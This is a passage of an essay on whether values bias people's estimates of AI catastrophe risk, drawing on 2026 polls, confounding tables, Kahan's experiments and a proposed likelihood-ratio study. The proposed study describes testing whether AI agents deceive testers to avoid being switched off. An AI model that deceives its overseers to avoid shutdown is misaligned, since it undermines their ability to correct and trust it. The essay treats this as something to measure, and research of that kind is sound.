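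A model has no career to protect, but its forecast is not independent of the debate, because the model learned from human writing that includes a great deal about AI destroying the world. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that researchers also do not yet know how far the models' success on ordinary questions extends to unusual ones, such as what would happen if some other event occurred first.

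### What the polls can show

Concern has also spread to people who have probably never read longtermist writing. A *Politico* poll surveyed 2,064 American adults online between September 13 and 15, 2026, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents called this outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters.

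In a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, 69% were men and their average age was 32. The *Politico* poll found concern in every political group, in both sexes and at all ages, so the movement's politics and demographics can't explain that concern.

Other polls found similar results. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that worry about jobs was common in both parties.

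These answers are hard to compare with a forecast. In Coleman and colleagues' survey, the median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%, which someone could honestly call a moderate risk. The public put the chance of a smaller AI disaster at 35%, about half of what superforecasters said, which also suggests that people who express alarm in a poll don't always give high probabilities when asked for a number.

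The public's fear may also differ from the fear of losing control of AI, which critics trace to effective altruism. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

A belief can spread because of a campaign. Jacob Coxon's resignation and warnings from company leaders filled the news in the week before the *Politico* poll. Respondents may have been reacting to the break-ins, to famous people's alarm or to a story that effective altruists had promoted for years. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in those leaders, which makes simple deference a less likely explanation.

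Nolan and Forlini suggest that anti-AI sentiment grew after the government began attacking effective altruism. The *Politico* figure can't establish this, because the interviews took place just as those attacks were starting and a single poll doesn't show a trend. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and got almost the same answers each time.

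To separate the effects of evidence and campaigning, pollsters would have to question the same people repeatedly and record what they had heard. If concern rose after the break-ins even among people who had heard about them only from skeptical sources, evidence would be the better explanation, whereas a rise only among people who had seen the warnings would be better explained by persuasion.

### When values and estimates don't match

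Some people share values but disagree about the risk. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both want a technologically transformed future, but they disagree about whether AI will kill everyone before it arrives. Pinker and Alexander also disagree about the risk, though both are committed to doing good on the basis of evidence. Other people have opposed values but reach similar conclusions about the danger. Torres rejects the techno-utopian future but thinks catastrophe is almost certain if technology keeps developing as it has. Cremer and Kemp also reject that future and consider advanced AI especially risky to build.

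These cases refute the claim that values determine the estimate, but not the weaker claim that values influence it, just as smokers who live to 95 don't show that smoking is harmless. To measure an influence, researchers have to compare rates in large groups and, ideally, ask the same people about their moral views, politics, knowledge of AI and estimate of the risk.

Knowledge matters because people who hold certain values may also know more. Suppose a survey of 100 longtermists and 100 other people found these average estimates:

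| | Know a lot about AI | Know little about AI | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermists | 12% (80 people) | 4% (20 people) | 10.4% |
| Others | 10% (20 people) | 3% (80 people) | 4.4% |

Most of the overall gap of six percentage points arises because more of the longtermists have studied AI. Among people with the same knowledge of AI, the gap is only one or two points, so the overall figure overstates the effect of values.

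A critic could still object that the longtermists' values led them to study the subject, and that most of what they read came from people who were already worried. Comparing only people with equal knowledge would then hide part of the influence of values. The survey should therefore measure knowledge of how AI systems work separately from knowledge of the arguments for danger. Field's survey asked about both, and its most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. But it didn't ask about longtermism or total utilitarianism, so its results can't fill in a table like this one.

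Existing data allow only rough comparisons. The *Politico* poll shows a ten-point difference between Harris and Trump voters, but it doesn't show how much either group knew about AI, and a vote is a poor measure of whether someone cares about future generations. The expert panel has better data because it records both affiliation with effective altruism and field of work. In its first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts of AI progress. If people's careers strongly biased such forecasts, those from company staff should have differed from the rest.

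Following the same people as their beliefs change is more informative than comparing different people, because many other things about them stay the same. Yudkowsky changed his estimate of AI risk while keeping his vision of the future, and Torres gave up that vision but still feared AI. Two famous cases prove little, since anyone can find examples to suit their argument. A study that followed a few hundred students from before they first heard of effective altruism could show whether their risk estimates usually change before or after their values do. It could also compare students who joined an effective altruism group with those who applied and didn't get a place.

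### The same numbers with the opposite conclusion

Surveys leave room for doubt about causes because researchers can't choose what people have read or whom they have met. Experimenters can at least control the evidence. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues showed people a table of results for an invented skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
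| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Of those who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Many people see the 223 users who got better and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime fell or rose in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. For half the participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct conclusion and left the arithmetic unchanged.

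People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. This effect of politics was largest among the most numerate people, but later attempts to replicate that finding have had mixed success. The finding also fits poorly with *Bayesian or biased?*, which found that more analytic thinkers ended up closer to what an unbiased reader would believe.

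Druckman and McGrath's criticism of research on climate opinion applies here too. Someone with good reasons to think that handgun bans reduce crime may double-check a table that shows the opposite, even if their only goal is to be accurate.

Thaler's experiments on political news avoid this problem by making every message equally surprising. A version for AI could ask people to estimate a figure, such as the percentage of agents in a safety test that lied to the testers, by choosing a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. Each person then gets a message saying that the true figure is higher, or that it is lower, from a source that is equally likely to be one that always tells the truth or one that always lies. Because the person considered both answers equally likely, the message gives them no evidence about the source, and an unbiased person should say there is a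 50% chance that the source is truthful.

A skeptic who gives "higher" messages a 40% chance of being true and "lower" ones 60% is favoring good news. A concerned person who does the reverse is favoring bad news, perhaps because it supports what they have said in public. Different starting beliefs can't explain either pattern, because each person's guess already reflects them. The experiment would detect a bias about facts such as test results, but it wouldn't show how much that bias had raised or lowered anyone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

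### Stating likelihood ratios in advance

A further experiment could combine reversed results with the kind of advance commitment that the cruxes provide. It might work like this:

1. Researchers recruit equal numbers of concerned and skeptical people and record their estimates of the risk.
2. Testers run the same trial on two AI systems, to see whether an agent will deceive people to avoid being switched off. They choose systems that turn out to behave differently, so that both results are real.
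3. Participants read the method but not the results. They may propose changes until both sides accept it as fair.
4. Each participant writes down how probable deception is if AI will cause a catastrophe, and how probable it is if it won't. They include the chance that the trial itself goes wrong.
5. The researchers randomly choose which of the two results each participant sees, then ask for a new estimate.

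Suppose Rosa, who is concerned, starts with a 20% probability of catastrophe, and Stefan, who is skeptical, starts with 1%. Both say deception is 60% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 30% likely if it isn't. Deception then has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 30, or 2, and honest behavior has a ratio of 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57.

| | Start | After deception | After honest behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 20% | 33% | 12.5% |
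| Stefan | 1% | 2% | 0.6% |

If people like Rosa rise to 33% after seeing deception but stay at 20% after seeing honest behavior, they are ignoring evidence that should lower their estimate. By Rosa's own numbers, deception has a 36% chance of turning up in the trial, so updating this way would raise her estimate to almost 25% on average, a rise she could predict before the trial. People like Stefan would show the opposite bias if they fell to 0.6% after honest behavior but stayed at 1% after deception.

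The advance statements answer most of Druckman and McGrath's objection. Participants have already accepted the method and allowed for mistakes, so they can't reasonably dismiss such trials as worthless after an unwelcome result. Some will still notice a real flaw they had missed. Randomly assigning the results deals with this, because an unbiased group should notice flaws equally often whichever result it sees.

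This test would need many more participants than the 22 in the adversarial collaboration. If half of the participants typically depart from their stated numbers, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between the two results would take about 400 people, with 100 for each result on each side.

Bias could also enter when participants estimate how likely each result is. Someone who doesn't want to change their mind can say that each result is just as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and so pass the test without ever changing their estimate. Researchers could ask such people to name an observation that would change their estimate, and could compare their likelihood ratios with those of forecasters who have no stake in the debate. If someone can't name such an observation, tests of AI systems can't correct their belief, whether their estimate is high or low.

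Writing the numbers down also exposes some inconsistent arguments. A concerned person may say that honest behavior isn't reassuring at all, because a dangerous AI would pretend to be honest. But if honest behavior is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, then so is deception, and that person can't treat deception as alarming either. They can consistently say that honest behavior is only slightly reassuring. Suppose deception has a 10% chance of turning up if a catastrophe is coming and a 1% chance if it isn't. Seeing it would multiply the odds of a catastrophe by ten, while seeing honest behavior would reduce them by only about 9%. A skeptic who considers deception highly alarming but very unlikely can accept the same numbers.
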